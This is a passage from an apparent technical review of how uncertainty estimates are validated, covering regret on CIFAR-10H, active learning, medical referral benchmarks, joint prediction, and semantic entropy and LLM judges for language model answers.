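Votes also depend on how researchers collect them. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) points out that the CIFAR-10H procedure included controls to keep human error low, such as removing workers who did badly on easy images. The training labels came from a different process, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) shows CIFAR-10 images whose official label contradicts the votes. A network that learned the official labels perfectly would have some regret relative to the votes, and no uncertainty method could be expected to detect that regret.

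Regret here also includes errors that don't come from a lack of data. It is measured against the best possible predictor, which the network may be unable to represent or training may not find. Regret therefore counts errors that all the networks in an ensemble share, which don't show up in their disagreement. A poor regret score may reflect such a shared error, even if the disagreement is the right size for what it measures. Regret does shrink with data, as epistemic uncertainty should. In a series of networks trained on randomly chosen images, it fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000.

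A bigger problem is that the regret ranking depends on the choice of loss. On CIFAR-10H, the pairwise correlations between the regret rankings under three losses were only 0.25 to 0.44. The evidential network ranked first under logarithmic loss, second under 0/1 loss and thirteenth under Brier loss. The 0/1 regret ranking agreed better with near-OOD detection (0.53) than with the logarithmic regret ranking (0.44). The disagreement between OOD detection and regret is therefore partly due to the use of logarithmic loss, although none of the three losses gave close agreement.

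The evidential network's first place also needs careful interpretation, because before rescaling it had the largest area of all fourteen methods, 0.814 against 0.112 for SWAG. It ordered its own regret well but had far more of it, so a user would be better off with SWAG. Ranking the methods by unscaled area still agrees only weakly with the OOD benchmark, with correlations of 0.14 for near detection and 0.10 for far detection.

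With fourteen methods, a rank correlation below 0.53 can't be distinguished from zero. If the methods are treated as a random sample, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.65 around 0.18, so a fairly strong correlation can't be ruled out either. The evidence for weak agreement is that it recurs across datasets, with all eight DCIC datasets giving values between −0.05 and 0.52.

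The higher correlations on APPA-REAL, 0.64 and 0.47, come from networks trained on the full distribution of guesses. They fell to 0.17 and 0.02 when the networks were trained on one label per photograph, as in most datasets.

The experiments used one network architecture per dataset and three random seeds (five on APPA-REAL). Results agree well across seeds on CIFAR-10H, but varying the seed doesn't test the effect of architecture. DDU's earlier results suggest that a different architecture could change its rank a lot.

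### The defender's reply

These experiments measure regret only on familiar images, where a defender of OOD tests can say epistemic uncertainty matters least. One of the five sources of epistemic uncertainty that Jiménez and colleagues list is a shift between the training and test data, which the regret test leaves out. A method might rank small errors on ordinary photographs badly but still clearly flag an input unlike its training data. On this view, the low correlations show that the two tests cover different parts of epistemic uncertainty, not that the OOD ranking is wrong about the part it covers.

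This is a good reply, and the wine experiment of Wizgall and colleagues partly supports it, because its OOD ranking largely matched the known truth when the OOD data were far from the training data. But uncertainty in that test tended to grow with distance from the training data, whereas the CIFAR-10H regret is concentrated on ambiguous images that may lie well inside the training distribution.

Anyone who gives this reply also concedes that OOD detection can't validate the estimates for familiar inputs, which are most of the inputs a deployed classifier receives. The networks had plenty of reducible error on such inputs, since regret made up 69% of their loss on CIFAR-10H.

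### Measuring regret on shifted images

Measuring regret under shift would settle much of this dispute. For known classes whose appearance has changed, this requires new votes on the changed images. Suppose everyone calls a sharp photograph a cat, but only 60% do after heavy blurring. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 on the blurred version has no regret. Against the old votes, its regret would be 0.511 nats, and the benchmark would count information that the blur destroyed as the model's error.

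Collecting these votes isn't very expensive. Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 for 200 judgments. At that rate, applying five kinds of corruption at three strengths to 1,000 images and collecting 50 votes on each corrupted image (750,000 votes) would cost about $5,600 in wages. Covering all 10,000 test images with the 16 corruptions and five strengths that Ovadia and colleagues used would cost about $300,000.

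The analysis would also have to report regret separately for each corruption strength. Otherwise, a program that only detects blur would score well on a mixture of clean and corrupted images, as it would at ranking errors.

Regret is harder to define for house numbers, because none of the ten classes is right and someone has to decide what the right answer is. One option is to add an eleventh answer, "none of these", that is correct for every foreign image. Under Brier loss, a ten-class network's regret on a house number is then at least 1.1 and rises to 2 as the network becomes more confident. On familiar images, only confidently wrong predictions have regret that high. The true regret would therefore separate SVHN from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and the OOD benchmark would become a reasonable regret test.

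However, this regret exists because the network cannot give the eleventh answer. Every plausible ten-class network shares that limitation, so even an exact posterior over such networks could show no disagreement. It is also debatable whether the eleventh answer is correct for the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100.

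## Are downstream tasks a better test?

Measuring regret takes dozens of labels per image. Another proposal is to use the uncertainty estimate in a task and check whether the outcome improves. Active learning uses the estimate to choose which inputs people label next, selective prediction uses it to choose which cases go to an expert, and exploration uses it to choose which untried option to test. A better estimate should help with all of these tasks, but the result also depends on the classifier and on the rule that turns the estimate into a decision.

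### Choosing what to label

The best-known rule for active learning with epistemic uncertainty is BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which Houlsby and colleagues popularised in 2011.

1. Sample several plausible models that fit the labelled examples, for instance with Monte Carlo dropout.
2. Compute the mutual information of their predictions for each input in a pool of unlabelled ones.
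3. Have a person label the input with the highest value.
4. Add this example to the training set, retrain, and start again until the labelling budget runs out.

Mutual information is the amount that a label reveals, on average, about the model's parameters. Most users want good predictions instead, and *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch et al., 2023) shows that labels can be informative about the model but almost useless for the predictions a user needs. In its example, a Gaussian process models a function whose values are related only at nearby inputs, and the user needs predictions between 0 and 1. Ten labels at 10, 20, …, 100 provide about 3.5 nats of information about the function, but almost none about its values between 0 and 1, because the covariance between the values at 1 and 10 is e⁻⁸¹. With more labels, spaced further apart, the information about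 the function grows without limit, while the information about its values between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

Large pools make this worse because they contain more unusual points. In a two-dimensional classification problem with a pool of 100,000 points, BALD kept selecting points at the edges of the input space and did far worse than random selection.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose a different score, the *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG):

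EPIG(x) = average over target inputs x* of I(y; y*)

Here y is the label of the candidate x, y* is the label of an input x* of the kind the model will be used on, and I is the mutual information between the two labels. Suppose a model has to tell 1s from 7s and is unsure whether a crossbar marks a 7. It is also unsure how people label a certain squiggle that never occurs in use. The label of a smudged digit with a crossbar would resolve the first uncertainty with 90% reliability, and the squiggle's label would resolve the second for certain. The smudged digit has a BALD score of 0.368 nats and the squiggle 0.693, so BALD selects the squiggle. If all the target inputs are clean digits with crossbars, the smudged digit has an EPIG score of 0.368 nats and the squiggle zero.

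*Redundant MNIST* is an experiment of this kind. The task is to separate 1s from 7s, but the pool contains all ten digits, and the other eight are all labelled "neither". EPIG beat BALD by a wide margin there and by a smaller one on an ordinary pool. It kept its advantage when Bickford Smith and colleagues drew the target inputs from the mixed pool. On three small datasets of telescope, satellite and speech data, it matched or beat BALD. An earlier paper, *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), also examined EPIG, along with a variant that subtracts from BALD any information that would still be missing after learning the test labels.

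BALD's failures aren't evidence that the mutual information was wrong, since a network trained mostly on 1s and 7s may well have learned little about 4s. An estimate scores well on the OOD benchmark if it is high on foreign inputs, but BALD would use the labelling budget on those same inputs. If the unlabelled pool contains them, the same high estimates could therefore lead to good OOD detection and poor active learning.

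Retraining adds another confound. BALD measures what a Bayesian update would learn from a label, but most users retrain a network by gradient descent, which may learn more or less from it. The final accuracy also depends on how well the method learns from a few hundred examples. In the *probly* benchmark, most of the deep ensemble's lead came from being a better classifier. One could remove this advantage by letting each method choose which examples to label, then training the same network on each method's choices. Even then, the method whose choices give the highest accuracy is not necessarily the best at estimating epistemic uncertainty, since Paplhám and colleagues showed that the true regret is not the ideal score for choosing examples to label.

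### Sending uncertain cases to a doctor

Selective prediction is closer to how a hospital might use an uncertainty estimate. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) introduces a benchmark of retina photographs, 35,126 for training and 53,576 for testing. The model decides whether an eye has diabetic retinopathy serious enough to threaten sight. About 19% of the test images show this. The model refers the images with the highest total entropy to a doctor and diagnoses the rest. A second test set, from India, has different patients and cameras. The table gives percent accuracy on all images and on the half with the lowest entropy.

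| Method | All images | Most certain half | India, all images | India, most certain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.3 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 81.1 |
| Single network | 84.2 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| Random referral | 84.2 | 84.8 | 76.9 | 76.9 |

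(Mean-field variational inference fits an independent bell curve to each weight of the network.)

All methods are about equally accurate without referral, so the differences in the second column come from how they rank the images by certainty. The single network and Monte Carlo dropout share the same trained weights. Leaving dropout on at test time and averaging 100 passes raised accuracy on the most certain half from 86.1% to 91.3%.

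Filos and colleagues conclude that capturing epistemic uncertainty helps, but their results show only that averaging over several plausible networks gives a better estimate of *total* uncertainty. This is a weaker claim because total entropy depends only on the average prediction.

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, repeated the test with a larger network and more methods. They trained on American images and measured the AUC on the Indian ones. The AUC here is the probability, given as a percentage, that a diseased eye gets a higher disease score than a healthy eye among the images the model keeps.

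| Method | No referral | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |

On the Indian images, referring the uncertain cases made the remaining diagnoses worse for most methods. Without referral, the AUC was higher on these images than on the American ones, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the problem. The ranking of the methods also flipped between the two sets of images. On the American images, mean-field variational inference had the lowest AUC of the twelve methods at 70% referral, and Monte Carlo dropout was among the best.

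Whether the uncertainty estimates on the Indian images beat random referral depends on the metric. Band and colleagues describe them as no better than random, but all twelve methods were more accurate with half the images referred than with none. The single network's accuracy was 86.2% without referral and 85.4% at 70% referral, while its AUC fell to 55.4%. A model could get similar numbers by calling every remaining eye healthy. If 15 of 100 eyes are diseased, its accuracy would be 85% and its AUC 50%. A clinic would care about the 15 missed cases, so AUC is the more useful measure here.

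In another test, Band and colleagues trained models without the severe cases and then tested them on those cases. A severe case often looks like a moderate one with stronger signs, so a model can be right to diagnose it confidently. A referral test doesn't penalize that confidence, whereas an OOD benchmark would count it as a failure. Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% accuracy on the severe cases after referring about half of them, and the single network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to do the same.

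### Catching errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make the general argument against OOD detection as a safety test in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They study *runtime monitors*, which reject a network's unsafe predictions while it is in use. They argue that a monitor should catch wrong predictions, and that OOD detection is only a proxy for this. Researchers usually have labels for their test images, so they can measure error detection directly.

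To see how good the proxy could be, they simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 combinations of familiar and foreign data, with two networks each. When the foreign images showed new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also makes mistakes on familiar images. With altered images of known classes, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions. For example, one network classified 93.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 80.4% after a mild increase in brightness. A detector that treats the brighter images as foreign would reject all of them, including those the network classified correctly.

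The 7% also depends on the mix of familiar and new images. At 93.7% accuracy, a classifier makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If the test adds only 100, the detector catches 100 of 730, or 14%.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors on both tasks, and the pairwise comparisons differed between the tasks. For example, the monitor Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at OOD detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of how to set a monitor's threshold, adopted error detection as its goal for the same reasons.

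This argument about monitors is convincing, but it doesn't provide a better test of epistemic uncertainty, because a monitor should also reject images that are merely ambiguous.

### Predicting several labels at once

Exploration is the task that depends most directly on the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a doctor has ten patients and an old treatment that cures 60% of them. A new drug has a 50% chance of curing any given patient, either because each patient's recovery is random or because the drug works for everyone or for no one and nobody knows which. Both cases give the same prediction for a single patient but different joint predictions for two patients.

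| | Recovery is random | Works for all or for none |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that patient 1 recovers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that patient 2 recovers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that both recover | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If recovery is random, the doctor should stay with the old treatment and expect six cures. If the drug works for all or none, the doctor should try it on one patient and continue only if it works, which gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 × 0.6 = 7.7 cures on average. A doctor who sees only the prediction for each patient would never try the drug.

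Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) prove in *From Predictions to Decisions* that a broad class of decisions requires accurate joint predictions, which are predictions of several labels together. An ensemble makes a joint prediction by multiplying each member's probabilities for the separate inputs, then averaging these products over the members. A single network only multiplies its probabilities, so its joint prediction treats the labels as independent.

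*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) turned this into a benchmark. A random neural network generates a classification problem with two input features and two classes. Each method trains on data from that problem and then predicts the labels of new inputs, either one at a time or ten together. Because the generating network is known, the benchmark can calculate how far each prediction falls short of the true probabilities, measured as regret under logarithmic loss.

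| Method | Regret, one label | Regret, ten labels together |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin Monte Carlo | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods performed almost equally when predicting single labels but very differently when predicting ten labels jointly. Disagreement among the members of an ordinary ensemble gave it almost no advantage over a single network. Adding a fixed random function to each member, which keeps their predictions different where data are scarce, cut the joint regret by a quarter. Langevin Monte Carlo, which samples from the posterior, did best but needed orders of magnitude more computation.

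Osband and colleagues then ran the methods on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and sees only that option's reward. Performance correlated strongly with the quality of joint predictions but not significantly with the quality of single predictions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same link for other decision problems.

Joint prediction also tests the size of the disagreement between ensemble members, which AUROC does not measure. Suppose the two members of one ensemble predict 0.9 and 0.1 for a class, the two members of another predict 0.6 and 0.4, and each member makes the same prediction for two similar inputs. Both ensembles average 0.5 on each input, but the first gives a 0.82 chance that the two inputs have the same label, while the second gives 0.52. The observed labels will fit one of these probabilities better.

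The main weakness of the evidence is that the problems are simple. Osband and colleagues found similar results with other generating networks, but the methods used the same kind of network as the generator, and they tuned every method on the testbed, including the strength of the prior functions. Researchers can't tune a prior this way on a real image dataset because it has no such generator.

### A different measure for each task

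A set of plausible models doesn't have a single uncertainty score, because every suitable loss gives its own split into epistemic and aleatoric parts. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) compared the logarithmic, Brier and 0/1 versions and found that a different one performed best on each task.

Hofman and colleagues prove that the best order for accepting inputs in selective prediction runs from the lowest expected loss to the highest. Benchmarks average the loss over all possible shares of accepted inputs, and the earlier an input is accepted, the more of these averages include it. With three inputs, the first accepted has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, the second 0.83 and the third 0.33. If their expected losses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, accepting them in that order gives a total of 0.55, and the reverse order gives 1.30. A model's own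 estimate of expected loss is its total uncertainty, calculated with the loss the benchmark uses. Researchers often evaluate epistemic estimates this way too, which Hofman and colleagues call questionable because the task rewards total uncertainty instead.

Mutual information, the logarithmic version, was best for OOD detection with CIFAR-10 models. With an ensemble, it detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.868 for the Brier version and 0.776 for the 0/1 version. Its lead over the Brier version on SVHN is smaller than the variation between runs, but it beat the Brier version with every method and OOD dataset tested. Hofman and colleagues warn that the result may depend on the kind of distribution shift.

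For active learning, the 0/1 measure was best on all the datasets shown. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, two models give one class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for the first image, and 0.55 and 0.40 for the second. Mutual information is higher for the first image (0.063 against 0.011 nats), though both models already agree on its class. The 0/1 measure is zero for the first image and 0.05 for the second, where a label could change the predicted class.

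The three measures came from the same sampled networks, so these results show which measure suits which task, not whether the networks represent the model's epistemic uncertainty correctly. If a paper uses mutual information for every task, a method may rank low at active learning only because mutual information is the wrong measure for that task.

### Do standard metrics predict good decisions?

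In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) study when a general metric ranks models by how useful they are. They call a metric *decision-aligned* with a family of decisions if, for some weighting of those decisions, it ranks models exactly by their average benefit.

In a yes-or-no treatment decision where needless treatment has a loss of c and a missed illness has a loss of 1 − c, the best policy is to treat when the probability of illness exceeds c. Accuracy puts all the weight on c = 0.5, where both mistakes are equally bad. The Brier score weights every c equally, and the log-likelihood weights c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at c = 0.5 and 101 at c = 0.01. Neither expected calibration error nor error detection, the task that Guérin and colleagues recommend for monitors, corresponds to any weighting. None of the standard metrics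 they examined is aligned with choosing the best k candidates from a list.

Schneider and colleagues propose explicitly choosing a plausible weighting and scoring models by their average benefit under it. In their case study, a wind farm sells electricity a day ahead and bids only when its forecast is certain enough. The researchers ranked the forecasting models by each metric and by profit, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

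| Metric | Median τ with profit | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Negative log-likelihood | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Error detection | 0.07 | −0.38 to 0.56 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| The two proposed metrics | 0.16 each | −0.16 to 0.38 and −0.11 to 0.42 |

A τ of 0.16 means that 58% of the pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% by chance, and both ranges include zero. Schneider and colleagues report better agreement in controlled experiments that used the same decisions as their metrics, and in two case studies on lending. The wind result is good evidence that standard metrics can mislead, but it gives only weak support for the claim that anyone has a general replacement.

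### Useful or correct?

A downstream task can show that an estimate is useful without showing that it is correct. Mutual information, which BALD uses, can be a good guide to which point to label next, but *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that it can still be a poor estimate of the uncertainty that more data would remove. Similarly, total entropy works for referral although it doesn't try to isolate epistemic uncertainty.

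Defenders of downstream tests can answer that there is no other sense of "correct". Hofman and colleagues, like Schneider and colleagues, start from the premise that nobody can observe true uncertainty, so researchers have to judge estimates by how useful they are. If uncertainty is by definition the expected loss of the best available action, then an estimate that leads to the best actions cannot be wrong in any other way.

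The reply is overstated, because the Neural Testbed has a correct answer for every prediction, and repeated labels provide an approximate one for real images. Most downstream benchmarks also ignore errors that would matter in use. Suppose two patients have true regrets of 0.2 and 0.05 nats, and referral is worthwhile only above 0.1 nats. An estimate that is ten times too small gives 0.02 and 0.005, so the clinic refers neither patient. A benchmark that scores only the order of the patients, as AUROC does, would still give this estimate a perfect score.

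Adding a fixed penalty for each referral would expose the mistake. Schneider and colleagues do this in their regression experiments, but they use the model's total variance. Testing epistemic uncertainty alone this way would require the true regret, which OOD benchmarks were meant to do without. Joint predictions avoid this problem because researchers can score them with one ordinary label per input. But the inputs in a batch have to be related, since the label of one random photograph usually reveals little about the label of another. Researchers also can't score joint predictions on images of house numbers.

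## How can uncertainty estimates for language model outputs be validated?

Researchers who test an image classifier know its training images and classes. For a language model they usually know neither, so they seldom test its uncertainty estimates by comparing in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets. Instead, they usually check whether the model's uncertain answers are wrong more often than its confident ones. This is useful, but it doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty, and the result depends on who decides which answers are right.

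### Why the dataset test transfers badly

Large language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to show that a question is unlike all of it. Many developers also release a model's weights without its training text. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) therefore excludes all density-based scores from its benchmark, because they need the training data. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) concludes that researchers have to construct out-of-distribution (OOD) text artificially.

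A CIFAR-10 classifier divides its probability among ten classes, whereas a language model divides it among all possible texts. A model that puts nearly all its probability on Paris being the capital of France may still split that probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Entropy over texts would include this variation in wording as uncertainty.

Estimating mutual information requires several plausible models. Few users can afford to train and run several large language models, so most methods sample several answers from one model. The standard split counts all of a single model's entropy as aleatoric, and Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that most methods for detecting invented answers measure this entropy. It can still indicate that the model lacks knowledge. For example, a model that never learned the Swahili word "kichwa" may answer "head" half the time and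 "tail" the other half.

### Four kinds of estimate

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Token probability* methods multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. This makes long answers look uncertain whatever they contain, since 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.12. Many methods instead average the logarithms of the probabilities and exponentiate the result, which gives 0.9 for any number of such tokens.

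*Stated confidence* is the number a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. P(True), a related measure, is the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is true.

*Agreement across samples* is the share of repeated answers that mean the same as the answer under test.

*Semantic entropy* also uses repeated answers, but measures how they spread over different meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calculates it as follows.

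1. Sample ten answers to the same question, changing only the random seed.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model decides whether they do.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the sums so that they total 1, and compute their entropy. If the token probabilities are unavailable, use the share of answers in each group.

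Suppose a model gives these five answers when asked for the capital of Australia.

| Sampled answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Canberra. | Canberra |
| It's Canberra. | Canberra |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | Canberra |
| Sydney. | Sydney |
| It is Sydney. | Sydney |

The shares of the two meanings are 0.6 and 0.4, so the semantic entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats. Treating every wording as a different answer would give ln 5, or 1.609 nats. The agreement-based confidence in "Canberra" is 0.6, the share of answers with that meaning.

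Mistakes in the grouping change the result. If the second model wrongly put the third answer in a group of its own, the entropy would rise to 1.055 nats. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar case where some answers gave a launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and marked the model as uncertain.

Small samples can also miss a possible answer. An answer that the model gives 10% of the time has a 59% chance of being absent from five samples and a 35% chance of being absent from ten.

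Semantic entropy measures total uncertainty, and Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate the epistemic part. A model asked to name any city in France might answer Paris, Lyon, Nice, Lille and Toulouse. Its semantic entropy would be 1.609 nats, the maximum for five answers, even though its epistemic uncertainty about French cities is low.

### Testing uncertainty against correctness

The usual validation measures how well an uncertainty score ranks wrong answers above right ones, expressed as an AUROC. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight models on five sets of questions in areas such as trivia, biology and simple mathematics. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for the entropy over wordings, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states.

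They aimed to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. They did not aim to detect errors that a model repeats consistently, but the test still counted those errors, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

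As with error ranking on images, a high AUROC supports using semantic entropy to decide which answers to check, but it doesn't show that the score measures a lack of knowledge.

### Who decides which answers are right?

Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare each answer with a reference answer, and checked its verdicts against human ones. Such checks are uncommon. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used an automated judge, such as a language model or a count of the words that an answer shared with the reference. Only 14 of those 61 compared the judge's verdicts with human ones.

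Random mistakes by a judge do limited damage. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if a judge flips each verdict with probability p, an AUROC of A becomes

A × (1 − 2p) + p

This form assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With p = 0.1, an AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.82 and one of 0.60 falls to 0.58. The best method loses the most, but the ranking of methods stays the same.

A judge's systematic mistakes can change the ranking of uncertainty scores. If a judge tends to reject long answers, any score that rises with length will look better. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how far a researcher could exploit this by picking a favourable judge for each set of questions. Answer length alone ranked in the top three uncertainty scores on 31% of the question sets with their reference judges, and on 56% with the most favourable ones. The share for the lowest token probability in the answer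 rose from 12.5% to 50%.

Ilia and Aziz compared automated judges with human verdicts on 100 answers for each combination of model and question set. They ranked seven uncertainty methods by AUROC and classed each judge as good, medium or poor by how well it matched the human verdicts. For four of the twelve combinations, the table shows how the method ranked first using human verdicts ranked on average with each class of judge.

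| Model and questions | Best method according to people | Good judges | Medium judges | Poor judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trivia | Stated confidence | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 7B, trivia | Agreement across samples | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Llama 8B, ambiguous questions | P(True) | 1.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3B, unambiguous questions | Average token probability | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

In nine of the twelve combinations, poor judges ranked the best method below fourth on average. Part of this drop is probably a selection effect, because a method that ranks first on only 100 answers has usually benefited from luck in the human labels and would tend to rank lower with any other labels. But selection can't explain why poor judges lowered its rank so much more than good judges did. Even judges of similar quality could produce quite different rankings, so Ilia and Aziz recommend comparing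 the judges' rankings directly with those based on human verdicts.

A language model is usually the best automated judge. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) compares several kinds of judge with four human annotators on 450 samples. Language models matched the annotators best, and most measures based on shared words or similar embeddings matched them poorly.

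Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging the AUROC over several language-model judges with different prompts. With one judge, the standard deviation of the result could reach 0.04, as large as many differences between methods, and four judges roughly halved it. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, so where possible it is better to use tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass unit tests. Uncertainty methods ranked differently on such tasks than on ordinary questions, so a method validated on trivia may not be the best one for code.

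### Errors that look certain

Sampling can't reveal an error that a model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer is wrong and fifteen random samples all mean the same as that answer. The table shows how well several scores separated each kind of error, self-consistent or not, from right answers for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

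| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Classifier on the model's internal states | 0.925 | 0.792 |
| The same, with a second language model | 0.941 | 0.866 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition, since answers that all agree have an entropy of about zero. The other scores, including a classifier trained to recognise errors, also got worse, and this is more informative.

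Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 40 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a large one makes 10 of each. Self-consistent errors, which sampling cannot detect, would then make up a fifth of the small model's errors and half of the large model's.

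Different models rarely make the same self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated Qwen2.5 14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one. Comparing separately trained models would therefore often reveal disagreement that repeatedly sampling one model does not. This is some evidence that the ensemble idea still works for language models, although it requires running a second model.

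### Questions with several right answers

The question about French cities shows how the correctness test can mislead, because the same model with the same knowledge can affect the AUROC in opposite ways. If the judge accepts any French city, the model is always right, and its high semantic entropy lowers the AUROC. If the reference answer is only "Lyon", the judge marks four of the five answers wrong, and the same entropy raises the AUROC.

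Ilia and Aziz included 100 ambiguous and 100 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of factual questions. People found answers to the ambiguous questions harder to judge. Agreement between two annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.75 on these answers and 0.88 on answers to trivia questions. The best AUROC among the uncertainty methods was lower on ambiguous questions than on unambiguous ones for Qwen 7B (0.68 versus 0.84), but nearly the same for Llama 8B (0.79 versus 0.78).

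### Is it only clustering?

In the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, Chen, Da and colleagues (May 2026) object to most of these methods. They argue that semantic entropy sorts answers into groups and measures how concentrated the groups are, much as a clustering algorithm finds groups in unlabelled data. The procedure doesn't check answers against the facts, so it can only measure whether a model is consistent with itself. They make the same argument about P(True), which they say tests whether an answer falls in a region of the model's internal states that the model associates with confidence. They exempt token entropy, deep ensembles and classifiers trained on labelled errors.

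They also show that the methods disagree. For one model on one question set, they listed the 10% of questions that each of three methods rated most uncertain. Any two lists shared between 15% and 37% of their questions, compared with the 10% expected by chance. All three methods are supposed to measure the same thing, so at least two of them must measure it poorly.

Their remedies include testing how many errors a method catches when it is allowed almost no false alarms, which would focus the evaluation on confident mistakes. They also want every method to pass tests on code or mathematics, where a program can check the answer, before anyone applies it to open-ended text.

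Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning to find the model's probability for each meaning. This doesn't show that the score is unrelated to the truth. An image classifier's probabilities are also internal to the model, and they can still be well calibrated because training fitted them to real labels.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) appeared six months before the position paper but is the best reply to it. It explains how training on text could make agreement, meaning how often a model's answers share a meaning, match accuracy. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's answers have the same meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Moving probability to the other meanings until the favoured one has 60% would lower the average loss by 0.023 nats per question. Pretraining minimises this loss, so it should find this simple improvement.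 The model can only make the adjustment if it can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed, because the change has to start with the first token.

This implies that pretrained models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Calibration may fail after training with rewards, which no longer minimises the same loss. It may also fail when the model reasons step by step, because the model can't predict its answer before it has done the reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations, with 50 sampled answers per question, and the results matched these predictions. Nearly all pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many models trained further to follow instructions were overconfident. Pretrained models that reasoned through school mathematics were underconfident, because their most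 common answer was almost always right but many individual attempts were wrong.

The reply shows that consistency has some connection to the truth. But when a calibrated model gives the same answer 95% of the time, that answer is still wrong on 5% of such questions, and the score doesn't identify which ones. The theory also covers only questions like those in the training text, so it offers the least assurance about unfamiliar questions, where epistemic uncertainty matters most.

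### Long scientific answers

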